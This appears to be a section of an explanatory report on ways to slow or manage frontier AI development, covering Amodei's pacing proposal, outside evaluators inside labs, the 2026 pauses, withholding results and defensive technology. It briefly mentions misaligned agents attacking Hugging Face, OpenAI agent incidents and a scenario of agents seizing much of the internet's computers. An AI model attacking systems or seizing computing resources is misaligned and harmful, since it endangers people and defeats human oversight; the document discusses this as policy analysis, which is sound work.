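Amodei's essay of September 2026 asks companies to give safety work more time without halting progress. He came to this view because AI had begun to help build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do with greater abilities. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

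Voluntary pacing can provide that time only if every developer near the frontier slows down by a similar amount and can see that the others are doing the same. Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this step lets others check what Anthropic is doing but does not slow the company down. The second step would also need the US government to exempt competitors' talks from antitrust law.

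#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic carried out the first step in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received company laptops, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks. METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed details.

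METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Rivals and governments would want such a figure before agreeing on a pace, but they could not have measured it from outside.

The arrangement still depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and CNA says both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

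By mid-October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had also signed an agreement with the White House to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

#### The pauses of 2026

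Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for more safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still says the company would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

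Both leading companies nevertheless held back some work later in the year. OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September, after incidents involving its own agents. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The delay let the company move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

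Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. If each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, it would take 26 generations of models to add up to a year's delay. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add up to a year in four to six generations. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, since developers could keep using older models for the research during the wait.

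Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. It also decides what counts as safety work, which the 14-day rule exempts. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Still, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, because it mentioned the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would be risky.

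Competition limits such restraint. If Anthropic's lead over the next developer is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Nothing obliged Google to wait for Anthropic, though its releases don't show that it was careless.

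The two governments that could have required everyone to wait showed little interest. Trump answered the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei's conditions won't have helped, since he wants to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China during any slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

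Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for the race to slow down. Amodei defends staying at the front because a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic for a particular safety measure to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the measure. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that a leading company also pulls the others towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own standards are far too low for the risk.

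So far companies have accepted delays of weeks or a few months, and each has chosen when its own delay ends. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop, since it could face lawsuits and new regulation if its agents attacked someone else. No leading company has yet kept waiting while a rival overtook it. Amodei does not seem to think voluntary pacing is enough, because in his November essay he asks for a law binding every frontier developer.

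### Keeping capability results private

Researchers can also slow others down by not publishing what they find. A state can force them to do this, but some have done it by choice.

In November 2018 MIRI, which then worked mainly on technical research, announced that it would keep most results from its new projects private unless it had a particular reason to publish them. It worried that a better understanding of AI might help others build powerful systems before anyone could align them. The policy also let its staff pursue ideas without first deciding whether they would be safe to share. Two years later MIRI reported that the research had largely failed, and it has since moved most of its effort to policy and public communication.

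MIRI's experience is weak evidence on whether secrecy slows down AI. As far as outsiders can tell, MIRI kept its results private, but nothing suggests that they would have helped anyone build a more capable system. The drawback of secrecy is clearer, since few outsiders could criticise the research or build on it. Belrose treats MIRI's failure as evidence against doing theoretical research without capable models, and the lack of such models may explain the failure better than secrecy does.

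Anthropic similarly held back a version of its Claude chatbot that was ready in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. The delay may have helped for a few months, but OpenAI's release started the rush that Anthropic had wanted to avoid.

Withholding a discovery works best when few groups can make it. Suppose several groups find a method independently, and each has a 90% chance of deciding to keep it private. The chance that all of them do so is 73% with three groups (0.9^3) and 35% with ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the group least worried about publishing decides for everyone.

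Supporters can reply that even a short delay is useful and does little harm, and that researchers know better than a government official which of their results are dangerous. But deciding whether to publish is hard when a result helps with both alignment and capability, which Belrose thinks are almost inseparable. A laboratory that withholds such a result also keeps it from everyone else trying to make models safe.

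After Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from the public would reduce misuse by customers, but the company could still use it to build the next one.

### Putting defensive technology first

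People could try to make the world harder to damage instead of slowing AI down. Bostrom argued in 2002 for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar case under the name "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive. Typical projects include writing software with fewer flaws, developing vaccines faster and building equipment that removes viruses from indoor air. AI safety technology, such as programs that monitor an agent for signs of sabotage, serves the same purpose.

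Defences have to reach the people who need them before attackers can use the new capabilities. The most encouraging evidence comes from computer security. Anthropic's staff fixed their 18,000 problems within months, although the number alone doesn't show how serious the problems were. Software fixes can also spread quickly. Air-cleaning equipment spreads much more slowly because somebody has to install it in each building.

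Many defensive tools also help attackers. A program that finds flaws in software is useful to whoever runs it first. The best ones increasingly rely on general-purpose models, so it is hard to favour defence without also supporting general capability. The alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues also depended on general capability, since their agents ran on one of Anthropic's most capable models.

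Scher and colleagues object more fundamentally that defences may fail against a superintelligence, which could find an attack that no human had thought of. They consider a halt the only acceptable protection against an AI takeover. Defensive technology looks more useful against weaker systems. In his September essay, Amodei fears that a group of misaligned agents could take over a large part of the internet's computers within 6 to 12 months. Work to fix flaws in those computers can start without an international agreement. It would reduce the number of computers the agents could take over and give people more time to respond.

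### If one developer declines

How much damage a single holdout does depends on how close it is to the frontier. The table assumes that all other developers cooperate.

| Option | The holdout is years behind | The holdout is at or near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research at the present pace | Researchers have time to develop methods that it can adopt later | Fails if it builds a dangerous system without using the methods |
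| AI-run alignment research during a lead | The lead survives | Little or no lead remains |
| Voluntary pacing | The others can slow down until it gets close | The others must speed up again or let it take the lead |
| Keeping results private | Works unless it finds the result and publishes it | Probably fails, because it can find the result itself |
| Defensive technology | Defences have time to spread | Works only against attacks that the defences can handle |

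Voluntary pacing and using a lead are the most fragile plans, because both depend on how far behind the next developer is. American companies are only a few months apart, so any one of them could make either plan impractical. Defensive technology is the least fragile, since a hospital with secure computers has some protection no matter who built the AI that attacks it.

Alignment research could still succeed without every company's cooperation if its results took little work to apply. Customers want models that do as they ask, so even a company that rejected every pledge would have reason to adopt a method that took a few days and made its product more reliable. The Anthropic experiment used 2,400 training examples, which suggests that fixes for some measurable failures could take that little work. But if making a superintelligence safe added a year of work, a company that skipped it could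 finish first, and alignment researchers could solve the problem without preventing the disaster.
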